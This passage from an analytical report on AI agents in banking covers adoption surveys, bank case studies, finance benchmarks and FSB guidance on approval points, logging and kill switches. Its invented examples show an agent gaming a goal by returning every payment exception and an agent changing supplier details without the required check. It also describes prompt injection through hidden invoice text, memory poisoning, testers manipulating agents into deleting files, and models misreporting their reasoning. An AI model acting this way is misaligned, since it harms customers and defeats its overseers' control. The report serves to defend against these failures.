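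| Under 50 employees | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| 50 employees or more | 31% | 26% | 43% |

Fintechs run more pilots, but the two kinds of firm are almost level excluding pilots. The Centre asked similar questions of 130 central banks and other financial regulators, and 28% reported piloting agents or going further.

Firms chose whether to take part, and the Centre warns that firms keener on AI were probably more likely to respond, which would push the total up. More than a third of the firms in the sample have fewer than 50 employees, and only about one in seven has more than 5,000. This probably pulls the total down, because the larger firms in the sample use agents more. It is unclear how far these two biases cancel out.

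A bigger problem is that the firms described their own AI use and nobody inspected what they were running. Just over half of them spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet the Centre notes that they report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Perhaps they do a lot with cheap products from outside suppliers. Some may also be counting a chatbot as an agent because its supplier calls it one.

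The Centre cites a survey by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, in which 21% of financial institutions had agents in production. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in AI adoption. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking adoption claims with "a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition and no good way to measure the return.

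Institutions are further along with generative AI in general, which includes most copilots. In the Cambridge survey, 71% of firms were piloting or using it. The Bank of Japan found that more than 90% of Japan's financial institutions use it, and most said it was usable but needed improvement in all areas, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026).

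As for what the agents do, TechCentral (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions. Individual banks give more detail.

### Agents at DBS, BNY and ING

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, has specialised agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). A credit assessment sets out whether a company is likely to repay a loan. Staff presumably still check the figures, finish the document and decide on the loan, since the agents produce drafts. The paper is a working draft that proposes a standard way to describe what an agent may do, and it gives the number of employees secondhand. It does not report how many hours the agents save or how much of each assessment staff rewrite.

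In The Business Times' *The next phase of innovation in banking*, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, gives a broader count of more than 430 AI use cases and 2,000 models. He describes the bank as moving from rule-based automation to agents, so most of these are probably older kinds of AI. Staff also send over a million prompts a month to DBS-GPT, which answers questions using the bank's internal knowledge and lets them build agents. The prompt count shows that staff use the tool but doesn't measure how useful it is, since someone who has to ask a question five times to get a usable answer adds five prompts.

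BNY, a US bank that mainly looks after securities for other investors, lets employees build agents on a platform called Eliza. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY's report that 20,000 employees are doing so and that the platform supports more than 125 live AI use cases, which is about 160 builders for each use case. Many employees may work on the same use case, or most of what they build may never go live. Either way, the number of use cases is the better guide to what the bank has automated, though it covers AI use cases of any kind.

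Staff decide what to build on Eliza, and new agents must pass a release-approval process. Their role after release depends on the agent. Hsu and colleagues point out that the set of agents on such platforms changes continuously, so a published count is out of date almost immediately. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms.

At ING, a Dutch bank and one of Europe's biggest mortgage lenders, back-office staff have to find and check the relevant details in each document in a mortgage application. An agentic system now extracts this information and can perform checks on it, Marco Li Mandri, ING's head of advanced analytics strategy, says in Computer Weekly's *How ING reaps benefits of centralising AI*. Staff stay in the loop, each with something like a "mini team". Li Mandri expects "quite some impact" on approval times if this works, but gives no measured saving.

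In a separate programme, ING has given its software engineers coding copilots and is giving other staff Microsoft 365 Copilot. In some markets, employees use the bank's AI tools 30 to 50 times a week. Li Mandri also says that 90% of ING's AI pilots reach production, against an industry average of 30%. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing what each company counts as a pilot, and a high rate could also mean that a bank starts only safe projects.

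Anti-money-laundering work looks like an obvious next candidate for automation. When monitoring software flags a payment, an analyst collects the account history and the customer's file, then decides whether the payment is suspicious. An agent could collect these records. ING says it is focusing on both money laundering and mortgages, with AI assisting staff, but Li Mandri describes a working agent only for mortgages. In the Cambridge survey, 27% of regulators are piloting or using AI to supervise firms' controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, which is a different task from reviewing a bank's own alerts.

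How much autonomy a bank gives an agent makes a large difference to staff. Hsu and colleagues illustrate one of their autonomy levels with an agent that monitors for improper trading. It closes low-scoring alerts itself, recording its reasons, and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. An anti-money-laundering agent built the same way would decide which payments analysts never review. An agent that only assembled the case file would save less time but would not make that decision.

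### Measured gains from AI in programming

The better evidence on productivity comes from programming. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 42% of the financial firms had fully deployed AI for software engineering, more than for any other use.

The BIS working paper *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of a copilot's effect on programmers' output at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In September 2023, Ant gave some teams CodeFuse, an LLM that helps write code, and did not tell other teams about it. The researchers paired programmers who used CodeFuse with similar programmers who did not have it. The users produced over 50% more code, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff.

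This design has a real comparison group, which most later claims lack. But the programmers who took up the tool may have been keener than their counterparts in ways the pairing missed. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily mean producing more working software. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so the 50% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Newer figures tend to be about agents and to lack a baseline. Hsu and colleagues cite Stripe, a payments company, which reports that its staff review and merge more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week. This figure doesn't show how much code Stripe's engineers would have written without agents.

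Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*. They studied agents at Zafin, a Canadian company that makes software for banks. Over two months, Zafin's developers used its agent platform, AIOS, on 49 requests for new features in two live products. One product calculates prices for hundreds of millions of accounts. The other helps bankers negotiate deals with clients, and most of its code is for the user interface.

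A product manager described each feature in the customer's terms. The agents then followed a fixed series of steps but chose how to carry out each one. People could review the request, the plan and the result. The developers later estimated what share of the total effort, from design to release, the platform had saved.

| | Pricing product | Negotiation product | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
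| Average estimated effort saved | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Average rounds of work per request | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Median rounds of work per request | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Average human interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Nobody built the same features without AIOS, so the savings depend on how much effort developers estimated the work would have taken. The saving is 1 − *A*/*B*, where *A* is the effort with the platform and *B* is the estimated effort without it, which a team leader double-checked. If the estimates were 25% too high, a 38% saving would really be 22.5%, while a 76% saving would still be 70%. The result for the negotiation product is therefore less sensitive to overestimates than the result for the pricing product, which has more complex code. If the estimates were too low, the platform saved more than the developers thought.

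Engineers had to steer, clarify or step in an average of 2.9 times per request, or about 140 times across 49 requests in two months. The median was two, so some requests needed much more help than others. The count does not include how long each intervention took, and answering a quick question takes much less time than fixing a bad plan. These numbers fit Daya and colleagues' conclusion that AIOS assists engineers under supervision and does not replace them.

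All six authors work for Zafin, which makes AIOS, as did the people who estimated the savings. The estimates show a saving on all 49 requests, which may be accurate but is also what one would expect from employees rating their own company's product. Daya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and call the results descriptive. They also did not measure the quality of the code or how easy it is to maintain. If the agents' code turns out to have more faults, later repairs will offset some of the effort saved in the first two months.

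### Why hours saved are not jobs removed or output gained

Even an accurate figure for time saved on a task would overstate the time saved on the whole job. Suppose a credit officer spends ten hours on each loan application, four of them drafting the assessment. An agent cuts the drafting to one hour, a saving of 75%, but the officer then spends an extra hour checking the draft. The application now takes eight hours, a saving of 20%.

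In a team of ten, that adds up to the working hours of two people, but in small pieces spread across everyone's week. The bank can do without two officers only if the other eight can take over their clients, even when many clients want to talk on the same afternoon.

Faster drafting does not necessarily lead to more loans either. If the credit committee already reviews as many applications as it has time for, the extra ones wait in a longer queue. The officers might instead use the spare hours to read borrowers' accounts more closely. That could reduce losses several years later, a gain that would not appear in this year's job or loan counts.

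The answers in the Cambridge survey roughly fit this reasoning. In technology, data and product teams, 79% of firms saw a positive effect on productivity, and 75% saw one in back-office work. Only 40% reported higher profits from AI, while 43% reported no change. Over the previous three years, 13% of firms saw AI reduce jobs and an equal share saw it add them. Value is also hard to measure, according to 55% of firms and 76% of large institutions. These answers are also opinions, but respondents who exaggerated every benefit would probably have claimed higher profits more often.

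In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report, firms that became more profitable through AI use agents more than firms whose profits did not change. Among the more profitable firms, 39% deploy agents, compared with 18% of firms with no change in profit. The gap is smaller when pilots are included, at 65% compared with 54%. One passage in the report makes the link between agents and profit look stronger than it is, because it compares the 65% of more profitable firms that pilot or deploy agents with the 18% of firms with no change in profit that deploy them. Agents may raise profits, or firms that were already doing well with AI may have gone on to buy agents.

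### The Bulletin's forecast after eighteen months

Bell and colleagues wrote that agents "could" transform central banks' workflows within a decade, by 2035. The word "could" and the 2035 date make the forecast almost impossible to refute this early, but one can still ask whether it gave the right impression of the pace.

The Bulletin would have been too cautious about when commercial firms would start using agents. In the Cambridge survey, which began six months after the Bulletin came out, nearly a quarter of firms said their agents were already past the pilot stage. By October 2026, US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents and how they can shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Regulators would have had little reason to ask this if banks were still only testing agents.

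Firms can use AI without being transformed by it. In the Cambridge survey, only 14% of firms regarded AI of any kind as transformational to their strategy. At DBS and ING, the agents draft and check documents in a process that people still run. This has changed some employees' daily work, but mortgage applications still go through much the same stages as before.

The forecast has held up fairly well for central banks. Their copilots are in daily use, as Bell and colleagues said, while agents that can change records or move money remain mostly plans. Bell and colleagues also reported that central banks expected to innovate more cautiously than private firms, because they tolerate less risk and have more stakeholders to consult. The Cambridge Centre also cites slow procurement, a lack of competitive pressure, and shortages of money and technical staff. If the Central Bank of Kenya gives agents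 a role in payments, that will test the forecast better than chatbots can.

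## How errors arise and spread in an agent's work

An agent with a role in payments would take many steps on live systems, and an early mistake could affect every later step. The agent can work from wrong or missing data, interpret its goal in a way nobody intended, act outside its task, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document. The examples below are invented.

### Wrong or missing data

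A bank's treasury department forecasts how much money will leave the bank during the day. Suppose an agent does this job, and one of the bank's systems starts reporting amounts in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The agent reads an outflow of $40 million as $40,000 and forecasts that little money will leave. A treasurer who asked a copilot for the same forecast would probably question that number, because the bank never has an outflow that small. Bell and colleagues warn that an agent may not recover from this kind of data error.

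The bank can write some of the treasurer's knowledge into the program, for example as a rule that rejects any forecast below half the usual outflow. That rule would catch the wrong unit, but not yesterday's file saved under today's date, which gives a plausible number. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) calls the reliability of data processing the bottleneck for financial agents. This seems likely for work on company accounts, where many steps consist of finding a figure and copying it correctly.

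Data can also be correct but too recent. Suppose an agent tests a rule for forecasting inflation on 2024 figures that the statistical office revised in 2025. The rule looks more accurate than it would have been in 2024, because the revised figures did not exist yet. According to *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a paper on testing financial agents, such look-ahead errors occur even when researchers choose the test conditions themselves.

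### A goal read in an unintended way

A payment exception is a payment that a bank's systems cannot complete automatically, perhaps because the account number lacks a digit. A manager tells an agent to clear the day's exceptions by noon. The manager wants it to repair the payments where possible but does not think to write that down, and the agent returns every payment to its sender. The list is empty by noon, but several hundred customers have failed to pay their suppliers.

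The FSB's draft lists unclear prompts and reward hacking among the causes of erroneous actions. In reward hacking, a system finds a shortcut to a high score without achieving the goal behind it. This agent returns payments that are difficult to repair, so it will appear to perform well if the bank judges it by the number of exceptions still open. The FSB also warns that such errors may appear only in live use. A test in which every payment was easy to repair would not have revealed this behaviour.

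### An action outside the task

Suppose the agent repairs a payment correctly and finds that the customer's stored details for a supplier caused the failure. It changes them so that future payments go through. The new details are correct, and the manager wanted fewer failed payments. But the bank requires staff to phone the customer before changing stored details, because criminals try to redirect payments by getting those details changed. The agent has permission to edit the record, so the change goes through without a call.

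In its final guidance, quoted by PYMNTS, the FSB warns that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries". CNA reports that a series of incidents in 2026 has made policymakers more worried that AI systems can get around their restrictions. Narrower permissions would have prevented the change to the supplier's details but would not have helped with the returned payments, because returning payments was part of the agent's job.

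### Hostile instructions in a document

An agent's context holds the bank's instructions alongside the text of any documents, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a document, which is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could write in white text on an invoice's white background that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account needs no further checks. A clerk would not see the text, but the agent would read it and might act on it.

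The FSB also describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's knowledge base to influence its behaviour over time. A planted note that one supplier's account changes are "pre-approved" could affect every later invoice from that supplier.

A copilot that reads the same hidden line can give its user a misleading summary, but it cannot change the account itself. Unlike ordinary bad data, prompt injection is a deliberate attempt to cause an error. A low error rate on ordinary invoices is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because the fraudster can keep rewording the line until one version works.

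### How one error affects later steps

In the treasury example, the agent's forecast is too low by nearly $40 million. The agent concludes that the bank has spare cash and lends it to another bank overnight. It then reports that the bank's liquidity is comfortable. Both later steps make sense given the forecast, so a reviewer who checks only the terms of the loan will find nothing wrong.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern more generally. A biased search result or a misleading intermediate answer can influence later tool calls, which makes it hard to trace the outcome to one component. The person supervising may see only the final output, and the logs that would explain it may belong to another company. The paper reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in March 2026, so it offers informed judgement, not a measurement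 of how often this happens. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, since each output stays in the context the agent uses for later steps.

Errors can also pass between agents. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) reports that dividing work among several agents makes them comply less well with policy. Its example is know-your-customer work, in which a bank establishes who its customers are and what risks they pose. The paper's instructions to the model include "do not assume a check has been run because it seems routine". That assumption is easier to make when another agent handled the case earlier. If an onboarding agent passes on a file without checking the customer's identity, a payments agent may take the file's existence as evidence that the check was done.

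### The chance that every step succeeds

A simple model shows why long tasks are difficult. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, meaning that success in one does not change the odds in another. The chance that all of them are right is then *p*ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows if *p* is below 1.

| Chance that each step is right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right | Steps at which success falls below half |
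|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 35 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would complete a 20-step task without error only about one time in three. To have a 99% chance of completing all 20 steps without error, it would have to be right about 99.95% of the time at each step, or make roughly one error in 2,000 steps. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them.

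Real agents often do better than this because they correct some of their own mistakes. If an agent finds and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they matter, the chance of success becomes (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With *p* at 95% and *r* at 80%, each step is effectively right 99% of the time, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Many steps can also fail without harm. If a search finds nothing, for example, the agent loses only a few seconds and can try again.

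Agents do worse when one error makes the next more likely or harder to repair. If an agent compares a deal with the wrong confirmation and then checks its answer against the same confirmation, the check will pass, so *r* is close to zero for that error. An error that was easy to undo at step 3 may also be impossible to repair by step 12, when money has moved because of it.

Links between errors also change how they are spread across days. The deal-checking agent handles 200 deals a day and makes two errors a day on average. If the errors are independent, staff have a few to correct on most days. If they all have one cause, such as a new document format, the agent might be right for 99 days and then wrong on all 200 deals on the hundredth. The average is the same, and flawless days are far more common in the second case, but a settlement team that can easily correct two deals before the close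 of business may be unable to correct 200.

### Tests on finance tasks

Bell and colleagues took their remark about agents' mixed results with flights and itineraries from BIS Working Paper No 1245, *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, by Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin (February 2025). The agents of that time are long out of date, so the paper is useful mainly as a record of the evidence central banks had when the Bulletin appeared. Researchers have since tested newer agents on work much closer to banking.

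*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks, developed with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. A typical task is to value a company in a spreadsheet or prepare slides for a client. The agent gets the files and data tools that a junior banker would use, and may have to produce several documents that agree with one another. Bankers needed five hours on average to do a task, and up to 21. For each task, experienced bankers wrote a list of pass-or-fail criteria, usually more than 100, weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical").

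OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models tested, but it still failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers rated none of its outputs as ready to send to a client. The lack of client-ready outputs follows from the number of criteria. Even an agent that met each of 100 independent criteria 95% of the time would produce a flawless set of documents only about once in 170 attempts. A bank would therefore want to know how long a person needs to correct the output, since senior bankers usually correct juniors' drafts too.

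Lau and colleagues identify inconsistency between documents as one of the main obstacles. If an agent corrects a sales forecast in the spreadsheet after making the slides, the correction can create a new error because the slides still show the old valuation. Tasks took up to 539 calls to a model, which leaves many opportunities for such errors. If every call had to be right, and each was right 99.9% of the time, a task of that length would succeed only 58% of the time.

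Agents scored similarly on investment research in August 2026. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 220 questions that investors might ask, using 11,543 marking criteria. Claude Fable 5, the strongest general model tested, scored 49.2%. A system from Samaya AI, the company that built the test, scored 56.0% at less than half the cost. Samaya has an obvious interest in that result, though it has published the test for others to run. The tasks and marking are different from those used in April, so the similar scores do not show that models stopped improving after that.

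Agents also did poorly at customer service, which looks easier than valuing a company. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called τ-Banking, in which agents answered simulated customers of a financial technology firm. The agents had to find the right policy among about 700 linked documents and then update the customer's account. The best succeeded on only about 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. Finding the policy was only part of the difficulty. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which builds on the same test, reports that the best models succeed on only about 40% of tasks even when they receive the necessary documents at the start.

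Agents' scores fell sharply when Shi and colleagues repeated the tasks. Their measure, pass^*k*, counts a task only if the agent solves it in all *k* separate attempts. The scores would not have fallen if each agent had always solved the same tasks, so agents must have solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. A bank that watches an agent handle one disputed card payment therefore learns fairly little about how it will handle the next.

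τ-Banking marks a task as successful if the final entries in the database are correct. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and other regulated fields, also examines how the agent got there. When a customer disputes a transaction, the agent may have to explain the customer's rights, obtain authorisation before acting, and avoid promises it cannot support. An agent can skip all of this and still file the dispute correctly. Tests that look only at the outcome therefore overestimate how reliable agents are.

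A model that scores well in tests may not perform as well in a bank's own agent. Zhang and colleagues found that the tools and software around a model strongly affected the quality of its answers. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the surrounding software also changed how well an unchanged model complied with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differed from model to model. A bank therefore has to test the combination of model and software that it will run, and test it again when its engineers change the software.

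Some features of these tests make the work easier than it is in a bank. *FINCOSMOS* points out that tests of financial agents fix the request at the start, whereas a client may change their mind halfway through. *BankerToolBench* shows the agent only information that was available on a chosen date, which is sensible for comparing models but removes the risk of look-ahead errors. A bank's agent would have to avoid these unaided. But researchers also choose hard tasks so that models do not all score close to 100%. The results therefore do not estimate how often an agent in use at a bank, such as ING's mortgage agent, misreads a payslip.

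### Time horizons and the cost of higher reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon, at which it succeeds four times in five, is always shorter.

The *p*ⁿ model gives a rough idea of how much shorter. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*H*), where *H* is the 50% time horizon. An imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the average length of a task in *BankerToolBench*, would therefore have a 0.5^(*t*/5) chance of completing a task that takes *t* hours.

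| Success rate required | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 95% | 22 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

METR estimates its horizons from test results, so its figures need not follow this pattern. Still, the example shows why an agent with a long 50% horizon can be unreliable on short tasks. On these assumptions, an agent that completes half of all five-hour jobs would fail about one ten-minute job in 44, which would be far too many for releasing payments.

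METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, so its time horizons do not measure how well agents do a bank's work. Human working time is also a poor guide to how much a mistake would cost. A clerk can release a $50 million payment by mistake in seconds, while an error in one paragraph of a market summary that took all afternoon may do little harm.

### Describing an agent's limits with a reliability profile

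Hsu and colleagues consider the consequences of an action more directly. They define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended limits, and propose that institutions state those limits in a standard profile for each agent. The profile covers a particular model together with its software, tools and permissions. This fits the finding that the same model behaves differently in different software.

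A profile has four parts. The autonomy tier states how much the agent does by itself, and the operational design domain states where it may work, including the type of customer, the data and the country. Lists of action classes state what it may and may not do. The control envelope records the safeguards around it. Hsu and colleagues adapted the tiers partly from the levels used for self-driving cars:

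| Tier | What the system does | What happens when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | The person is already in charge |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, on request | The person carries on |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving each material action | The person carries on |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | A person takes over after a handover |
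| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system goes into a tested safe state and notifies a person |
| U | Has no specified limits, fallback or permitted actions | Nobody has defined this |

The copilot in the deal check is at T0 because it only compares documents and replies. The agent that marks matching deals and refers the others is at T3. The tier depends on how the agent is used in practice, so an agent that the bank set up as T2 counts as T3 if its reviewers approve everything by reflex.

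The twelve action classes run roughly from easy to hard to undo. Reading data comes first, followed by analysis, drafts and recommendations. Later classes include changes to internal records, messages to customers, payments and regulatory filings. The last two, changing access rights and creating other agents, can expand what the system can do. Based on actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The copilot's user can still stop the transfer, but one careless click sends money that the bank may not get back.

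Their example payment-exceptions agent is at T2, so it may read and analyse records, draft messages and write internal notes, but it may not move funds or contact customers. Under this profile, the agent in the earlier example could not have returned the payments. Another example agent investigates possible money laundering in retail accounts. An invented fact in one of its reports counts as a failure, however well the agent performs on average. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or safeguards change materially.

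Hsu and colleagues also recommend repeated tests with outdated data, unclear instructions, attempts to provoke prohibited actions, and hidden instructions in outside documents. These tests cover all four sources of failure above. Testers have to treat agents that work together as one system, because together they can do things that none of them could do alone. For example, one agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it.

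Ranking actions by how easily someone can undo them overlooks what other people do in response to those actions. Marking a deal as "verified" changes an internal record, and a clerk can reverse that in seconds. But if the settlement team has already released $50 million because of the mark, reversing it does not bring the money back. The profile can include the consequences of failure as part of the agent's domain, but only if whoever fills it in knows who relies on the mark.

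The profiles are still a proposal, and the simplest kind contains only an institution's untested beliefs about its own agent. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They also leave open which of the profile's measures best predict real incidents. Until someone compares profiles with incident records, a bank can use the profiles to find an agent with more permissions than its task needs, but not to estimate how often that agent will fail.

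## Approval points, limits and stop controls

Even if a bank cannot estimate how often an agent will fail, it can decide what the agent may do by itself, where it must wait for a person's approval (an "approval point"), and how staff can stop it.

Approval points are possible because an agent can act only through tool calls. Suppose the model writes a call to pay a supplier $40,000. The program that receives the call compares it with the bank's rules, finds that this amount needs approval, and holds the call. An employee then sees the payment and its supporting documents. If the employee approves it, the program runs the call and adds the result to the agent's context. Otherwise, the program adds the refusal, and the model has to choose another step.

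The program that runs the agent has to enforce any rule requiring human approval. If the bank only writes "ask before paying more than $10,000" in the agent's instructions, the model may fail to follow the line, or hidden text in an invoice may contradict it. Each approval also has to cover one exact tool call. If an employee approves a $40,000 payment and the agent can still edit the account number, the money could go to a different account, so the program should cancel the approval whenever any detail changes.

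### Six forms of human oversight

In its June 2026 draft, the FSB lists six common forms of human oversight. Institutions are to choose among them based on the harm an error could cause, how independently the system works, what is technically feasible and what the law requires.

| Form | What the person sees | What the person can do | Example or typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Every proposed decision, before it takes effect | Approve or reject it | Approving a health insurance claim |
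| AI in the loop | Alerts from an AI system that monitors performance | Investigate and respond | An institution with too many AI uses for staff to watch |
| Human on the loop | Selected cases, such as those with a low confidence score | Take over or override | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
| Human in command | The system's overall effect | Set its guardrails and how much it does alone | Highly autonomous systems, such as agents |
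| Kill switch | Signs that something is wrong | Halt the system or restrict it | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | A decision that a customer disputes | Reconsider it and offer redress | An appeal against a refused loan |

An institution can use several of these controls for one system. The chatbot could hand difficult conversations to staff, have a kill switch, and give customers a way to dispute what it told them.

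Human-on-the-loop oversight works only if the person has time to step in. If an agent handles a payment every two seconds and an employee needs five minutes to notice a problem, 150 payments go through first. This kind of oversight also depends on the system flagging the right cases. The FSB's chatbot alerts a person when it detects frustration or receives more requests than it can handle, but a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer triggers neither alert.

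AI in the loop can monitor thousands of actions, more than any team could read. But a monitoring model may miss the same problems as the agent, and people can respond only to the alerts it raises. The FSB says institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

Contestability depends on someone having a reason to complain and enough information to do so. Borrowers may appeal when a bank wrongly refuses them a loan, but probably won't when it wrongly grants one. In the draft, the FSB also accepts that institutions need not always tell customers that they use AI, but it suggests telling them when AI might materially influence a decision about them, and what rights they have to an explanation or appeal. A right of appeal is of little use to someone who lacks this information and assumes that an employee read the application.

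The right form of oversight can change while a system is in use, so the FSB suggests setting triggers for switching between forms. For example, a bank might let an agent classify invoices with a person on the loop, but require a person to approve every decision if accuracy in the weekly sample falls below 99%. The FSB generally prefers institutions to set such thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise, a manager with a backlog could decide afterwards that 97% was good enough. The FSB concedes that setting thresholds in advance may be harder for agents.

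Institutions also need to prepare for oversight when they design the system and the reviewers' jobs. In the draft, institutions reward staff for good oversight decisions, record when people override the AI, and use those records to improve both the system and the review. They also assign monitoring after launch to staff who did not build the system, because developers may be slow to conclude that their own agent should be switched off.

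### Identity and access

Individual identifiers also let staff suspend one agent without suspending others. If five agents share a login, staff have to suspend all five. The bank can attach permissions to each identifier too, so that an agent comparing invoices with orders can read them but not change them.

The FSB describes "dynamic" access management, in which software grants, changes or withdraws access in real time depending on the circumstances. For example, an agent might be able to open a supplier's file only while processing that supplier's invoice. If hidden instructions then led it to try to copy every supplier's file, it could open only that one.

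The FSB also applies least privilege to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent uses for part of its task. Otherwise, an agent without permission to edit supplier records could pass the edit to a sub-agent that has that permission.

The draft gives the example of an institution that starts cautiously, assigning a few agents simple operational tasks and keeping them away from financial accounts, customers and anything that involves legal or regulatory compliance. Staff run each permitted task repeatedly, at different times, to look for deviations. They also try to make the agents do things that are not permitted, and investigate whenever an agent fails to follow its checklist. This limits what the agents can save the institution at first, but mistakes at this stage do little harm.

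### Prohibited actions

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study from a large life insurer, whose testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Instructing an agent not to delete files is weak protection against this. Removing that permission from the agent's login is stronger, because any attempt to delete files will then fail, however persuasive the manipulation is.

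A list of prohibited actions will always have gaps, because the people writing it have to imagine each bad action in advance. It is safer to list what the agent may do and have the program block everything else. The FSB comes close to this in the draft, which recommends prohibiting some actions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the agent's original scope, including steps nobody thought to prohibit.

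Refused calls can help staff spot problems with an agent. An agent that tries once to open the payroll database may have misread a file name, but if it tries forty times in an hour, the problem is probably in its instructions or a document it has read. Staff should find out which before letting it continue.

### Controls on payments

The FSB recommends requiring approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, barring agents from direct access to payment systems, and recording every transaction an agent takes part in. A value threshold does not stop a large number of small payments, and dual authorisation protects large ones only if two different people give the approvals. The UK's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, in which public authorities and financial firms work together, keeps a library of scenarios for testing. In a scenario it added in 2026, which the FSB describes,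 an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts for theft, fraud and unauthorised transactions. Someone with two such accounts could give both approvals, so the ability to create accounts needs at least as much protection as the ability to make payments.

Denying an agent access to the payment system is the strongest of these limits because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right threshold. It also takes the most time, and an institution that wants payments to go out at night would need staff on duty to send them.

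### Logs of intermediate steps

An agent's final report contains only the outcome, so the FSB recommends that institutions also document its key intermediate steps. The log can include the agent's reasoning for each decision it made by itself, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success.

That last item would have helped the payments team in the earlier example, whose agent cleared its list by returning every payment to the sender. A log entry reading "success: no exceptions remain open" would have shown a manager on the first day that the agent's goal differed from the bank's.

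Records of tool calls are better evidence of what an agent did than records of its reasoning. The program that runs a tool call can record it independently of the model, whereas the model writes the account of its own reasoning. The FSB, in an example about an insurer's language model, notes research showing that a model may describe one set of steps while following another. If an agent writes that it checked an invoice against the order, but the log contains no call to open the order, the agent did not do the check.

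The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), a trade body for banks and other capital market firms, says it is unclear whether reasoning traces and action logs satisfy regulatory requirements to explain an AI system's decisions. It also reports that major AI providers often have proprietary logging and safety controls, so a firm that uses several providers may have to build separate monitoring for each. If two agents from different providers handled parts of one payment, staff would then have to piece together two kinds of record.

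### Stopping an agent

A kill switch can restrict a system without shutting it down completely. The FSB's use of the term includes gradually moving a system from autonomous to human operation. Staff might first stop an agent from preparing new payments while it continues to sort invoices, then switch it off if the problem persists. People are more likely to use a partial stop. An employee with a mild suspicion, for example, may be willing to put one category of supplier payments on hold but hesitate to halt them all.

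The stop switch should work even if the model ignores an instruction to stop. If staff suspend the agent's identifier, the bank's systems reject its calls whatever the model writes. This works only for systems that check the identifier, so the agent could still use any system it can reach without that check.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Suppose somebody stops an agent after it has prepared a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid. After a restart, the agent may find the invoice still marked as unpaid and pay it again. The bank can prevent this by giving each invoice a single payment reference and having the payment system reject any reference it has already processed.

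Stopping the agent also doesn't correct its earlier work. If it has misread a new invoice format since 9 am, staff have to find everything it has prepared since then and hold it back, which is quicker with good logs. Somebody also has to do the agent's work in the meantime. The FSB's advice on outside AI providers includes the ability to continue a service manually as one possible exit strategy, which requires staff who still know how to do the job.

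### The October changes and the industry's reply

The FSB took comments on its draft until 22 July 2026. Respondents included banking associations from the US, Germany and Spain (FSB, 2026). DIGIT reports that the final version was published on 15 October and, like the draft, has 12 practices, with four on the whole organisation and eight on managing AI from design to retirement.

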